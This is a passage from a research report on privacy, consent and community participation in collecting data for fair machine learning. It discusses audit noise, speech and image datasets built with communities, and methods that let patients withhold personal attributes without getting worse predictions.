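The error depends on the privacy parameter ε and the size of the group. The standard way to protect a count is to add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. When ε is 0.5, that is about 3 people, which hardly matters in a group of 680. When ε is 0.05, it is about 28 people, which would shift the group's error rate by about 4 percentage points, nearly as much as the 5-point gap the auditor is looking for. In a group of 6,800, the same noise would shift the rate by 0.4 points. Simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, fit this pattern. Noisy totals were reliable with 1,000 people when ε was about 0.5, but required more than 5,000 when ε was about 0.05.

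Those figures assume that noise is added once, to the total. If noise is added to each person's answer instead, small groups become much harder to measure. LinkedIn protects its members' answers this way, with ε at 4.5, which is weak protection by itself. Each answer has a 94.7% chance of staying the same, and otherwise changes to one of the five other groups at random. For a group that makes up half of those who answered, nearly all the resulting labels are correct. For a group that makes up 1%, fewer than half are, because the people wrongly labelled as members outnumber the real members. An analyst can correct for this on average, but the estimate for the small group will still be much less certain.

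### Who agrees to take part

The encrypted hiring audit and the audit on people's phones both depend on people disclosing which group they belong to. He et al. surveyed job seekers in European countries about sharing data for encrypted audits of hiring software. They recruited 833 people and analysed 795 responses. Participants rated each feature of a possible audit, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable).

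| Feature of the audit | Average acceptance |
|---|---|
| Anonymised and encrypted data | 76 |
| The same, with the data split between organisations | 86 |
| Research centre stores the data | 77 |
| Commercial company stores the data | 57 |
| Regulator or auditing agency runs the audit | 74 |
| Developer of the hiring software runs the audit | 64 |
| No payment | 40 |
| $5 gift card | 80 |

Asking for more data did not put people off. An audit that asked for demographic data, qualifications and hiring decisions scored 75, while one that asked only for demographic data scored 67. The researchers suggest that people could see how the extra data would help. If so, an organisation that minimises data until its audit can detect little may also lose volunteers.

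People also misjudged how much payment would persuade them. It came last, with 8% of the total weight, when they ranked the features directly, but first, with 24%, when they chose between complete designs. Paying people who need money can make their consent less free, which is a problem for an organisation that relies on consent. The EU's AI Act allows some use of special category data to detect bias, but the survey suggests that it would be hard to find volunteers for an unpaid audit run by the software's developer.

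Non-white survey participants were somewhat more willing than white participants to share data with only basic protection, scoring 80 against 74. This is encouraging because an audit needs enough people from minorities. But all participants had already signed up to answer questions online for money, and none had to hand over real data to an employer's software.

Relying on volunteers can also bias an audit in a way that encryption and larger samples do not fix. Suppose the true errors are again 15% for B and 10% for A, but people in B who experienced an error are half as likely to take part as everyone else. The measured error for B would be about 8%, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the system was more accurate for B than for A. To notice the problem, the auditor would need some information about the people who refused, such as whether the system had made errors on them.

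## What happens to coverage and accuracy when communities help collect the data?

Refusals can weaken training data as well as audits. If people in group B distrust the hospital, few of them will record their coughs for it, and its model will be trained on little data from them. A patients' association might persuade more of them to take part. Its members may also know which symptoms to ask about and how to reach people who never fill in online forms. But organising this takes time and money, the dataset may be small, and the patients who respond to an association may differ from those who don't.

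The effect of community participation on accuracy is hard to isolate. A clean test would compare the same model trained on two datasets of equal size, one collected with a community's help and one without. Instead, researchers usually compare a model before and after it trains on the new data. That shows how much the new data change the model's accuracy, but not whether participation made the data better.

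### Queer speakers in open speech datasets

An open invitation to contribute data can still miss a whole group. In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) audited six English datasets that researchers use, or are likely to use, to check whether speech technology works for different kinds of people, and compared them with two small datasets that queer researchers made with their own community. The auditors work at Meta, which produced two of the six, Casual Conversations v2 and Fair-speech.

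| Dataset | Speakers | Queer speakers | Recruitment | Licence allows AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 22.0 | 94,911 | 0% | Open appeal online | Yes |
| Casual Conversations v2 | about 5,567 | 1.44% | Paid speakers | No |
| Fair-speech | 593 | 0% | Paid speakers | No |
| Edinburgh accents | 122 | 0.82% | Crowdsourcing | Yes |
| English Dialects | 120 | 0% | Crowdsourcing | Yes |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | 0% | Volunteers | Yes |
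| Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech (MAGES) | 14 | 100% | Word of mouth, social media | Yes, after a meeting |
| Palette of Transmasculine Voices | 20 | 45% | Social media | No |

The percentages amount to about 80 people in Casual Conversations and one in the Edinburgh dataset. A developer who wanted to train a model on queer speech could not use the recordings of those 80 people, because the Casual Conversations licence allows only testing.

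The audit relies on gender labels, so it does not count a gay man who describes himself as male. The zeros have different causes. Nobody in Common Voice chose the labels "transgender" or "non-binary", though some queer people may have contributed under another label. Fair-speech had recordings from non-binary people, but its makers excluded these because there were too few and they wanted to avoid showing skewed results. An auditor who uses Fair-speech therefore cannot see how a system treats non-binary people.

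Sheppard and colleagues measured representation but did not test any speech system. For accuracy, they cite Attanasio and colleagues, who found that every model they tested on an earlier version of Common Voice did worse for speakers whose gender was recorded as "other". There were only 8 to 86 such speakers per language, so only a large gap could be measured reliably.

Sheppard and colleagues attribute the shortage to four tensions between the habits of AI researchers and the needs of queer speakers. One is between scaling and inclusion. People who risk discrimination by identifying themselves have a reason to stay away or withhold the label, and a larger dataset doesn't weaken that reason, even though in theory a large enough open dataset would include everyone. If 1% of speakers are transgender and only one in twenty of them will say so, the share labelled transgender stays at 0.05% however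 many people contribute.

Engaging a community also slows data collection, because trust takes time to win, whereas crowdsourcing gathers thousands of voices quickly. For the two queer datasets, researchers recruited people through their own networks, after an ethics review. Of the other six datasets, only the Edinburgh one has a disclosed ethics review, although companies may hold reviews they don't publish.

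Open access to data can also conflict with contributors' autonomy. Researchers value open data, but voices are hard to anonymise, and someone could use recordings labelled as queer to build software that guesses people's sexuality. The researcher who runs MAGES therefore meets applicants before releasing the recordings. Other communities prefer openness. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, describes StammerTalk, a project led by speech researchers who stutter. Its community argued for releasing its recordings to the public.

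Fixed categories fit badly with fluid identities. Common Voice asks people to choose one of four labels, so a transgender woman has to pick either "transgender" or "female". Speakers in the Palette dataset described themselves in their own words, and several combined identities that Common Voice treats as separate. A person's voice can also change with coaching or hormone therapy. Fluid identities complicate group performance fairness, because computing a group's risk requires deciding who is in the group. One option is to collect free descriptions and let the speakers help decide how an audit should combine them.

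### Deciding what a good result looks like

Communities can also provide a standard for judging a system. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with three disability organisations: one for blind and partially sighted people in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for little people in the United States. Each organisation chose 400 real photographs that showed its members as they wanted the public to see them, sorted them into themes and wrote a description of each.

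The researchers fed 100 of each organisation's descriptions to three image generators, and a designated leader from the organisation rated the 300 resulting pictures from 1 to 5. These ratings reflected priorities that standard measures don't capture. For example, the leader of the Kenyan organisation for blind people would give a high rating to a picture of a blind student using a device with their hands in the right place, in a class with sighted students, even if the device looked slightly wrong.

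The researchers trained a separate model, called a community scorer, on each leader's ratings and tested it on new pictures that the same leader had rated. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the pictures identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Community | Best standard measure | Same model without the ratings | Community scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
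| Blind and partially sighted people, Kenya | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| People of short stature, Kenya | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.35 |
| Little people, United States | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The ratings helped, since the same model was useless without them. The model with ratings did better than the strongest standard measure in all three communities, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of them.

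The community data changed how well the researchers could measure picture quality, but not the pictures that the image generators produced. The scorers also worked as filters, though. The untrained model let through 95–100% of the pictures that the leaders rated 1 or 2, while the community scorers let through 20–50% of them and kept 69–90% of those rated 4 or 5. Users would see better pictures on average if the generator had produced at least one good picture to choose from.

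Collecting 300 ratings took a lot of work. The Kenyan organisation for blind people held a workshop with 16 people and consulted more than 50 over three months. The ratings then depended on the judgement of one leader, who agreed only moderately with their own earlier scores when rating some pictures again six months later. Where a community supplied fewer than 300 ratings, its scorer was unreliable. The researchers also removed the most offensive pictures before the leaders saw them, so nobody knows how well the scorers would detect those.

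A community may restrict how others use the data it helps collect. *Terms of Care* (2026) reports that one disability organisation's licence barred for-profit companies from using its pictures, which would also stop them from improving their image generators with those pictures.

Expert knowledge can matter more than volume in a text dataset. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) follows Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds online safety datasets with people who have experienced or worked against abuse. Contributors to its list of more than 650 slurs recorded how severe each one was, whether people used it casually, and whether it targeted caste, religion or gender. For another dataset, 23 contributors wrote 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing the safety of language models, in six 90-minute workshops. If everyone attended every session, each prompt took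 about six minutes of a contributor's time. The organisers found it harder to decide how to pay experts fairly and what rights contributors should have over the finished datasets.

### Masakhane and the value of speakers who check

Masakhane, a network for machine translation in African languages, showed early on that participation could produce results across many languages. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, report that it grew to more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries within a year. Masakhane required no formal training, and someone who joined to translate school materials could learn to build a model. Thirty-three participants contributed 46 benchmark models, mostly for translating English into African languages.

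Most of these models learned from religious texts that missionaries had translated. The usual evaluation held back some of those texts and calculated a BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. Eleven volunteers corrected the models' translations of other material, including a COVID-19 survey. A second BLEU score compared each model's output with the corrected version, which is an easier test because the reference starts from the model's own words.

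| Language | Training sentences | BLEU on religious texts | BLEU after speakers corrected the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 |

The Dendi speaker had to rewrite almost all of the model's output, even though the model scored about as well on the religious texts as the Pidgin model and not far below the Igbo one. Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the standard score overestimated quality for every language except Yoruba, but their own figures show that Swahili also did better on the new material and Shona did about the same.

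The speakers could also help explain the errors. Igbo and Yoruba had almost the same amount of training data, but Igbo has many dialects. The training texts mixed these dialects, while the person correcting the translations had to choose one. More text of the same kind might not have helped.

Masakhane provides good evidence that participation can extend coverage and expose misleading measurements. It did not compare its models with models outsiders had built from the same texts, so it cannot show that participation made the models more accurate.

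### Speech recognition before and after

Speech projects have reported accuracy in more detail, using the word error rate. This is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

People with impaired speech are among the hardest to record. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages* (Salihs, Wiafe and colleagues, 2025) describes recruiting 57 speakers of Akan, a Ghanaian language, through speech therapists and local organisations. Nearly all had cerebral palsy, and those speakers needed about four hours to produce 30 minutes of recordings. The team had expected them to record alone with an app but ended up assigning each a facilitator. Remote recording, which works well for similar projects in English, attracted few people.

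The team first trained a model on about 100 hours of typical Akan speech. Its error rate was 29% for typical speakers, but the median for 11 speakers with impairments was 85%. Further training on impaired speech lowered that median to 70%. The error rate fell for every one of these speakers but still ranged from 47% to 85%, so none of them could rely on the system. The team mostly blames the quality of the data. Some transcribers, for example, had "corrected" what the speaker said.

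*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of speech in 27 African languages. African universities and organisations led the collection, own the data and agreed to release it openly. Google's researchers gave technical support and guidance.

The speech recognition part has about 2,340 hours of transcribed speech in 19 languages, from 5,021 people who described pictures in their own words. Training on it cut the average error rate of Whisper, a widely used speech model, from 122% to 51%, and that of Google's Gemma 3n from 98% to 43%. The error rate of a third model, MMS, fell from 51% to about 40% on the 17 languages tested both before and after training, and was 42% across all 19. The gains carried over to recordings from other projects. On one East African dataset, Whisper's error rate fell from 115% to 55%.

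More data did not make every model accurate in every language. After training, Whisper still had error rates of 93% in Amharic and 106% in Malagasy, while Gemma reached 41% and 23% with the same recordings. Whisper breaks Amharic characters into fragments and often fails to reassemble them, and in Malagasy it keeps repeating syllables. Speakers can supply all the data a developer asks for and still get a poor system because of the developer's choice of model. Delgado and colleagues found that participants can rarely influence that choice.

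*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing methods of collection. Local coordinators and language teams gathered 3,000 hours of read and spontaneous speech in seven South African languages. The researchers trained one copy of Whisper on the Swivuriso dataset and another on NCHLT, an older collection of read speech. The Swivuriso model had an error rate of 24% on Swivuriso speech and 29% on NCHLT speech. The NCHLT model had an error rate of 71% on Swivuriso speech and 14% on NCHLT speech.

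Training on more natural speech seems to have produced a more robust model, but participation is only one possible reason. NCHLT clips average under five seconds and Swivuriso clips about 22, so the model trained on NCHLT, the older dataset, was also tested on recordings much longer than its training clips. NCHLT was still the better choice for transcribing only short, read sentences.

### How many hours are enough?

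Marivate and colleagues also trained models on 50, 150 and 250 hours per language. Averaged over the seven languages, the error rate fell from 26.9% to 19.6% and then to 17.9%. The first extra 100 hours reduced the error rate about four times as much as the next 100. Each model went through its data only once, so models with fewer hours also had less training, which exaggerates the benefit of more speech. *WorldSpeech* (2026) found a similar pattern, with the steepest gains in the first 200 hours and diminishing returns after 500.

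These curves give a community grounds to ask why a project needs more data. Much of the recorded speech also goes untranscribed. The WAXAL partners collected more than 14,100 hours of speech for recognition and transcribed about a sixth of it. In *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025), trained local facilitators helped collect 626 hours, and the team trained its transcription model on 98 hours with human-corrected transcripts. Models can learn something from untranscribed speech, so the rest is not necessarily wasted. But if a project is limited by what it can pay transcribers, recording more people adds to the privacy risk faster than it improves accuracy.

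### What consent and fair pay cost

People can consent to each use of their data and receive good pay without having any say in the project. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a dataset collected this way, FHIBE, which Sony AI built to test computer vision systems for bias. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Contributors described their own pronouns, ancestry and appearance, and can withdraw at any time without losing their pay. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. But Sony's researchers designed the dataset and commercial vendors recruited the people, so it was not participatory in the sense of shared decisions.

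The vendors supplied 28,703 photographs for about $308,500, and checks, legal work and a data platform cost roughly $450,000 more. That comes to about $74 for each published photograph, excluding the salaries of 25 staff who worked on the project at least part-time. A dataset of photographs without human subjects cost $1.08 an image, not counting researchers' time.

The team rejected 5,855 photographs from the dataset because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and another 3,848 because someone other than the person pictured might have submitted them. Good pay may have attracted fraud, particularly since vendors offered more for people who were hard to recruit. The suspicious photographs more often showed older people, so removing them left even fewer older people in a dataset that already had few.

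FHIBE measures accuracy but does not improve it by itself. The models that Xiang and colleagues tested tended to do worst for older people and people with darker skin or African ancestry, though the pattern varied between models. One model, BLIP-2, got a person's gender wrong five times as often for people whose pronouns were "she/her" as for people whose pronouns were "he/him".

Researchers could sometimes use the detailed descriptions to find a remedy that required no more data about the disadvantaged group. Face verification was less accurate for people who used "she/her", and the researchers traced this to greater variety in their hairstyles. They suggest making models robust to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more women's faces. Recording more about each person in a small test set can therefore avoid the need to collect photographs of many others.

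Consent also affected how the photographs looked. Contributors tended to stand near the camera and in the centre of the frame, and many models scored better on FHIBE than on photographs taken from the web. A company that tested its system only on pictures like those in FHIBE might overestimate how well it works elsewhere.

### Who joins, and who leaves

Participatory data collection replaces one kind of selection with another. Swivuriso, a speech dataset in seven languages, recruited through digital campaigns, community outreach and universities, and most people recorded at home. About two-thirds of its clips come from people aged 18 to 29 and only 0.4% from people over 60. Three of the languages have no contributors over 60, although the dataset covers health and farming, where older people are likely users. The project also required identity documents and facial checks to prevent fraud.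 This meant collecting more personal data from participants and may have put some people off.

Recruiting through trusted networks can also leave people out. Sheppard and colleagues warn that a project that recruited through Queer in AI, a network of researchers, would mostly reach English speakers from richer countries. The Akan project found people through therapists, schools and care facilities, so it was likely to miss those without access to any of them.

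Selection can continue after a system launches. If a voice assistant keeps misunderstanding some users, they may give up on it and stop supplying recordings. The next model is then trained on less of their speech and works even less well for those who remain.

Suppose each group's error is again 5% + 1/√n, where n is now the group's number of contributors, and data from one group does not reduce another group's error. Each year, the company trains a new model using only that year's contributions. The share of a group's potential contributors who stay away is four times that group's error the year before, so after an error of 10%, 40% stay away.

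| Potential contributors | Error if all contribute | Contributors in the long run | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 6.1% | about 6,760 | 6.2% |
| 400 | 10.0% | about 210 | 11.9% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 0 | No data to learn from |

The largest group loses a quarter of its contributors with little effect, while the smallest falls from 100 contributors to 40, then 17, then none. With these numbers, any group with fewer than about 210 potential contributors eventually disappears from the data. The factor of four is invented, and real groups often benefit from each other's data, but the example shows how a small initial disadvantage can become permanent.

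Keeping the records of people who leave would stop the error from rising, since the model could still learn from those records. Deleting them promptly protects those people's privacy but allows the error to rise. The company might not notice, because the people the model gets wrong most often would be missing from its measurements, as in an audit that relies on volunteers. The group's measured error could therefore fall as they leave.

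Nekoto and colleagues describe a related loop in translation. For languages such as English and French, existing texts made good translation systems possible, and those systems encouraged people to produce more text. Many African languages have little to read online and poor tools, so few people write in them online and the tools stay poor. In May 2020, for example, Luo had 4.2 million speakers but no Wikipedia articles.

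Participation can weaken the loop by giving people a reason to contribute that does not depend on how well the system already works. Masakhane's volunteers corrected almost useless translations because they wanted better ones for their languages. Pay can give such a reason to people who cannot afford to volunteer.

### When a small dataset is enough

For any group of people, a dataset's total size matters less than how much of the data comes from that group. The open dataset Common Voice is huge overall, but Marivate and colleagues count only nine hours of recordings from 28 speakers across six South African languages. Swivuriso, which organised its recruitment, has more than 2,300 speakers across seven.

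Data from a few people can be enough to reveal a serious failure. The first model's average error across the 11 Akan speakers with impairments was 85%, give or take about 5 percentage points, compared with 29% for typical speech. A sample of 11 speakers could not, however, reveal a gap of 3 points.

Small datasets can also suit tasks that need a few recordings or judgements of the right kind more than a sample of the whole population. Researchers have used MAGES, which has 14 speakers, to create synthetic voices with a wider range of genders, and WAXAL uses only four to eight voice actors per language for synthetic speech. Three hundred ratings were enough to train a useful picture filter.

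Speech recognition is different because the system must handle speakers it has never heard. The Akan project's 57 speakers helped, but the system still got nearly half the words wrong for the test speaker it recognised best. A community that wants a dependable recogniser will probably need many more speakers and hours of recordings, so it must either accept more collection or rely on data from similar speakers elsewhere. A few dozen carefully chosen recordings may be enough if the community wants to show that an existing system fails its members.

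## Can people withhold personal data without getting worse predictions?

People who give recordings or medical records to a training set mostly help other people. When a hospital later uses the model to predict a patient's risk, it asks the patient for data too, and the patient expects a better prediction in return. Declining to answer at this stage removes nothing from the training set, so it can't make the model worse for anyone else. Sometimes it doesn't make the patient's own prediction worse either, because answering can make a prediction less accurate.

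Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained models to detect sleep apnoea in 1,152 patients, with and without using their age group and sex. Including the two attributes lowered the error rate from 20.4% to 19.4% overall and from 38.1% to 26.8% for women under 30. But it raised the error rate from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These are errors on the training data, but women over 60 and men under 30 also lost accuracy on test data.

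### How an answer can make a prediction worse

Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, illustrate the problem with 101 imaginary patients:

| Patients | Who has the disease | Prediction without age and sex | Prediction with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 older women | Nobody | No | Yes (24 errors) |
| 25 younger women | Everybody | No (25 errors) | Yes |
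| 25 older men | Everybody | No (25 errors) | Yes |
| 27 younger men | Nobody | No | No |

The second model adds one number to the risk score if the patient is a woman and another if the patient is older. Each number has to be large enough to produce a "yes" by itself, so together they also produce a "yes" for older women. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all 24 affect older women, who previously had none. If older women could choose the first model, there would be no errors at all. Younger men get the same prediction from both models, so the hospital has no reason to ask for their age and sex.

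Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for the fair use of such attributes. Every group should get predictions at least as accurate as it would get from a model without the attributes, and at least as accurate as it would get by claiming to belong to another group. The example fails both conditions, and older women would get more accurate predictions by saying they were younger men.

### Why guessing can do harm

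Many models cannot handle missing values, so developers fill them in with guesses, which is called imputation. In the example, even a correct guess harms an older woman who declines to answer. Wrong guesses cause further harm.

Suppose 60% of patients are men, with a 30% risk of a disease, and 40% are women, with a 10% risk. A model that never uses sex predicts 22% for everyone, which is 12 points too high for women. If the hospital instead uses sex and assumes that anyone who leaves the question blank is a man, a woman who leaves it blank gets a prediction of 30%, which is 20 points too high. Men who leave it blank get a better prediction than 22%. But if both sexes are equally likely to leave it blank, the average squared difference between the predicted and true risk for these patients is two-thirds larger than if the model predicted 22% for all of them.

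Using data on 7,797 intensive care patients, Joren and colleagues built a model that predicted deaths with an error of 20.7% when it had each patient's age group and HIV status. A model that used neither had an error of about 21.7%. When they filled in both attributes from similar patients' records, the first model's error rose to 29.4%. On the sleep apnoea data, the same kind of imputation lowered the error from 29.3% to 27.9%, so it isn't always harmful, but patients who decline to answer can't rely on it.

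*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) shows that filling in a patient's missing test result with the average for their own group, though it seems fairer, can widen the difference between groups in how wrong the guesses are. Suppose doctors test nearly everyone in group A but only the sickest patients in group B. The average result in B is then much too high for an untested patient in B, and the average across all patients may be closer.

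Withholding data harms predictions more when the model was trained on complete records. *Learning from Anonymized and Incomplete Tabular Data* (Lange, Vanidage and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who withheld some values and gave others only roughly, such as an age band. With complete data, the average F1 score across four datasets was 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When between a third and two-thirds of the values were missing or coarse at prediction only, standard imputation scored 0.47. The paper's own method, which expands each incomplete record into up to two plausible complete ones, scored 0.62.

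When the training data had the same kinds of gaps, a model that used the incomplete records unaltered scored 0.69. A model can learn what a blank or "aged 30 to 39" usually implies if its training data include examples. Giving a rough value instead of none either helped or made little difference.

*Fairness without Imputation* (2021) proves that filling in blanks one way during training and another way during prediction can bring back a gap between groups that training had removed. Groups that leave more blanks are more exposed to this mismatch. Experiments in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) found that the more values one group was missing, the harder it became to keep a model both accurate and fair.

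### Telling patients what an answer is worth

Joren and colleagues propose "participatory systems", in which patients see how much an answer should improve their prediction before they decide whether to give it. Here the patient chooses, whereas in the active-learning experiments described earlier an algorithm chose whom to ask. A developer builds the system in five steps:

1. Train a pool of models. One uses no optional attributes, and the others use various combinations of them. Some learn only from one group's records.
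2. Arrange the questions as a tree. A patient starts at the root, having disclosed nothing, and each answer leads along a branch.
3. At each point in the tree, assign the model with the lowest training error for the patients who would reach it. The model may use only what those patients have disclosed.
4. Use separate validation data to test whether each further answer reduces error for the people who would give it. Remove any option without good evidence of a gain.
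5. Show the estimated gain beside each option that remains.

Let R(g; m) be the risk for group g under model m. If m₀ is the model for people who disclose nothing and h is the best model trained without the optional attributes, the system has to satisfy

R(g; m₀) ≤ R(g; h) for every group g.

Each further answer must also lower the expected risk for the group that gives it. Both conditions concern group averages, so an individual patient may still get a worse prediction after answering.

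The simplest version lets patients disclose everything or nothing. A "flat" version lets them pick any combination of attributes at once, and a "sequential" version asks for one attribute at a time. In the intensive care data, the sequential system estimated that for patients over 30 with HIV, giving their age after their HIV status would reduce prediction error by 21.5 percentage points. Those under 30 would gain nothing, so the system removed that option.

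Joren and colleagues tested the method on six clinical datasets and report better performance across all groups, with less data requested, on all six. These are the results for the sequential system with logistic regression:

| Prediction | Optional attributes | Error, usual model | Error, sequential system | Share of attributes requested | Gains by group, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | Age, sex | 29.1% | 24.3% | 58% | −0.4 to 13.8 |
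| Death after cardiogenic shock, first dataset | Age, sex, race | 21.4% | 10.2% | 83% | 3.1 to 20.9 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock, second dataset | Age, sex, race | 19.4% | 15.7% | 92% | −1.6 to 9.8 |
| Death within five years, colon cancer | Age, sex | 37.0% | 36.1% | 75% | 0.2 to 1.7 |
| Death within five years, lung cancer | Age, sex | 19.6% | 18.9% | 58% | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Death in intensive care | Age, HIV status | 20.4% | 11.1% | 75% | 4.3 to 17.2 |

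The last column compares each group with a model that uses none of the optional attributes. Overall error and data requests fell in all six datasets, but "all groups" is too strong, because one group in the second shock dataset did significantly worse than it would have without disclosing anything. One sleep apnoea group also did slightly worse, but not by a statistically significant amount. The flat system still requested every attribute in three of the six datasets.

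Most of the improvement came from having more models to choose from. For sleep apnoea, letting patients opt out of the usual model lowered the error only from 29.1% to 28.9%, while the larger pool of models lowered it further to 24.3%. Letting patients decline to answer therefore seems to do little harm to accuracy, but a hospital could use the same pool and still require everyone to answer.

No patients made real choices in these experiments. The researchers assumed that people would answer whenever it helped them, and left the question of how people respond to the displayed gains for future work.

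### Protecting people who say nothing

Withholding information can reveal it. If patients with HIV give their age only when they benefit from doing so, a patient who withholds it is probably under 30. Joren and colleagues' system does not use that inference, but a model trained on records with those ages missing could.

Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022), in *I Prefer Not To Say*, want to prevent models from drawing conclusions from a person's decision to withhold data. In their example, a health insurer offers customers an optional fitness app. Three customers live in the same state and have the same basic plan. Two share their fitness scores and cost $3,000 and $5,000 to treat, while the third doesn't share a score and costs $64,000. An ordinary model learns to predict $64,000 for similar customers who don't share. Leemann and colleagues argue that it should predict $24,000, the average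 for all three, because that prediction uses only the information the customer agreed to disclose.

Let b be the required information, z the optional information and y the outcome. For squared error, the protected prediction is

- E[y | b] for someone who withholds z, averaged over everyone with the same b;
- E[y | b, z, shared] for someone who discloses z.

A developer can achieve this by changing only the training data. For every record that includes the fitness score, the developer adds a copy with the score deleted. The records without a score then have costs of $3,000, $5,000 and $64,000, so the model learns their average, $24,000. If several attributes are optional, the developer makes a copy for every combination of deletions or deletes values at random.

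Leemann and colleagues tested this on eight real datasets. In six of them they deleted values themselves, with a probability that depended on the value. These are three of the results for people who withheld an attribute:

| Prediction and withheld attribute | Favourable predictions, usual model | Favourable predictions, protected model | Errors, usual model | Errors, protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
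| Diabetes, glucose level | 45% | 61% | 31.4% | 34.0% |
| Reoffending, number of prior offences | 33% | 51% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| High income, education | 11% | 14% | 12.8% | 13.4% |

The protected model treated these people almost exactly as a model without the attribute would. It removed the penalty for withholding data by predicting less accurately for the people it protects. Overall, when people shared only information that helped them, the protected model's error on these three tasks was 1 to 4 points higher than the usual model's, but still 0.1 to 2.7 points lower than that of a model that never used the attribute.

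Protection can also cost money. An insurer that charged the three customers their predicted costs would collect $32,000 and spend $72,000. It would have to absorb the $40,000 difference or raise everyone's premiums.

### When a gap is a warning

A patient who withholds data from an insurer may want a low prediction, but a patient at risk of a heart attack needs an accurate one. Nobody appears to have published a replication of either method or reported using one in a clinic. The closest parallel in medical practice is PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for predicting heart disease. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* (Krishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a base equation and expanded versions with up to three optional predictors.

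For a 50-year-old woman with otherwise average risk factors, the result of an optional urine test can put her estimated ten-year risk between 0.9% and 4.0%. An index of social deprivation moves it only between 1.6% and 2.0%. She can see from these ranges how much an answer could change the estimate, but not how much more accurate it would be.

Even PREVENT's base equation requires cholesterol and kidney tests. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* (Harris, Bilker and colleagues, 2026) cites a health system in which 52% of cholesterol values were missing and only 31% of eligible patients had complete data. The patients with missing values hadn't refused a test, and many probably had poor access to care. PREVENT underestimates risk most in the groups with the most missing data, including uninsured and Black patients.

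Harris and colleagues propose a separate model that needs no laboratory results, trained on everyone whether or not they have had the tests. Its output resembles the protected prediction. But Harris and colleagues also suggest using the absence of a test as a predictor, which would break Leemann and colleagues' rule. Suppose 80% of otherwise similar patients have had the test and have a 10% risk, while the untested 20% have a 25% risk. The protected prediction for an untested patient is 13%, about half the true risk.

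*Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023) supports using such information. It proves that when the fact that a value is missing helps predict the outcome, filling in missing values can lower the accuracy that any model can achieve under a group fairness constraint, even with unlimited training data. The protection therefore makes more sense for setting a price than for deciding whom to examine. A hospital could also ask patients whether it may take a missing answer into account.

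### Measuring the gain for a small group

Patients can make an informed choice only if the hospital can estimate how much sharing their data improves predictions for people like them. In the first shock dataset, Joren and colleagues tested their system on a fifth of the 1,341 patients, split into eight groups, or about 34 patients per group. A 20-point gain in a group that size comes from about seven patients.

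Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, calculate how many people a test needs. Suppose there are k yes-or-no attributes, and the hospital wants to know whether every group gains at least ε. Let v be the highest acceptable error rate for the test, averaging false positives and false negatives. With equal groups, a worst-case guarantee for a yes-or-no prediction requires at least

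ln(1 + 4 · 2^k · (1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

people in each group. With three attributes, a gain of 5 points and v at 25%, that is 880 per group, or about 7,000 people in all. With 100 people, one attribute and a gain of 1 point, every possible test has a worst-case error rate above 40%, close to the 50% of a coin toss.

Cornelis and colleagues also tested a model that predicts which intensive care patients will stay more than three days. Adding age and race reduced the overall error by 0.3 points but raised it by 2.2 points for non-white patients aged 18 to 45. Even with data from 13,337 patients, the researchers could not reliably tell whether every group gained at least 0.2 points, the minimum they had set.

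Joren and colleagues' system removes options that lack good evidence of a gain, which protects patients from pointless questions. But it may also remove options that would help small groups, because the hospital has too few of their records to detect the benefit.

### Other people's answers

Both methods depend on training data that include the optional attributes. Joren and colleagues had the age, sex, race or HIV status of every patient in their training sets. Leemann and colleagues' method requires data from enough people who disclose an attribute to learn what it predicts, as well as outcomes for people who withhold it.

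Once patients start declining to share attributes, new records will have gaps that may differ between groups. Joren and colleagues warn against retraining on these records alone, and suggest asking patients separately whether they would disclose an attribute to improve the system. The hospital would also need some of these attributes for fairness audits, since the system stops asking for an attribute when it would not improve the patient's prediction.

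When making a prediction, a hospital can often ask for less data, let patients choose what to disclose, and reduce errors for most groups. This is possible because earlier patients supplied the data used to train the model. A patient in group B can withhold her age without making her prediction much worse, as long as the training set includes the ages of many others in B. If everyone in B kept their age out of the training set, no model could learn how age affects risk in B, and disclosing her age would not improve her prediction.

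## What does the law allow and require when these aims conflict?

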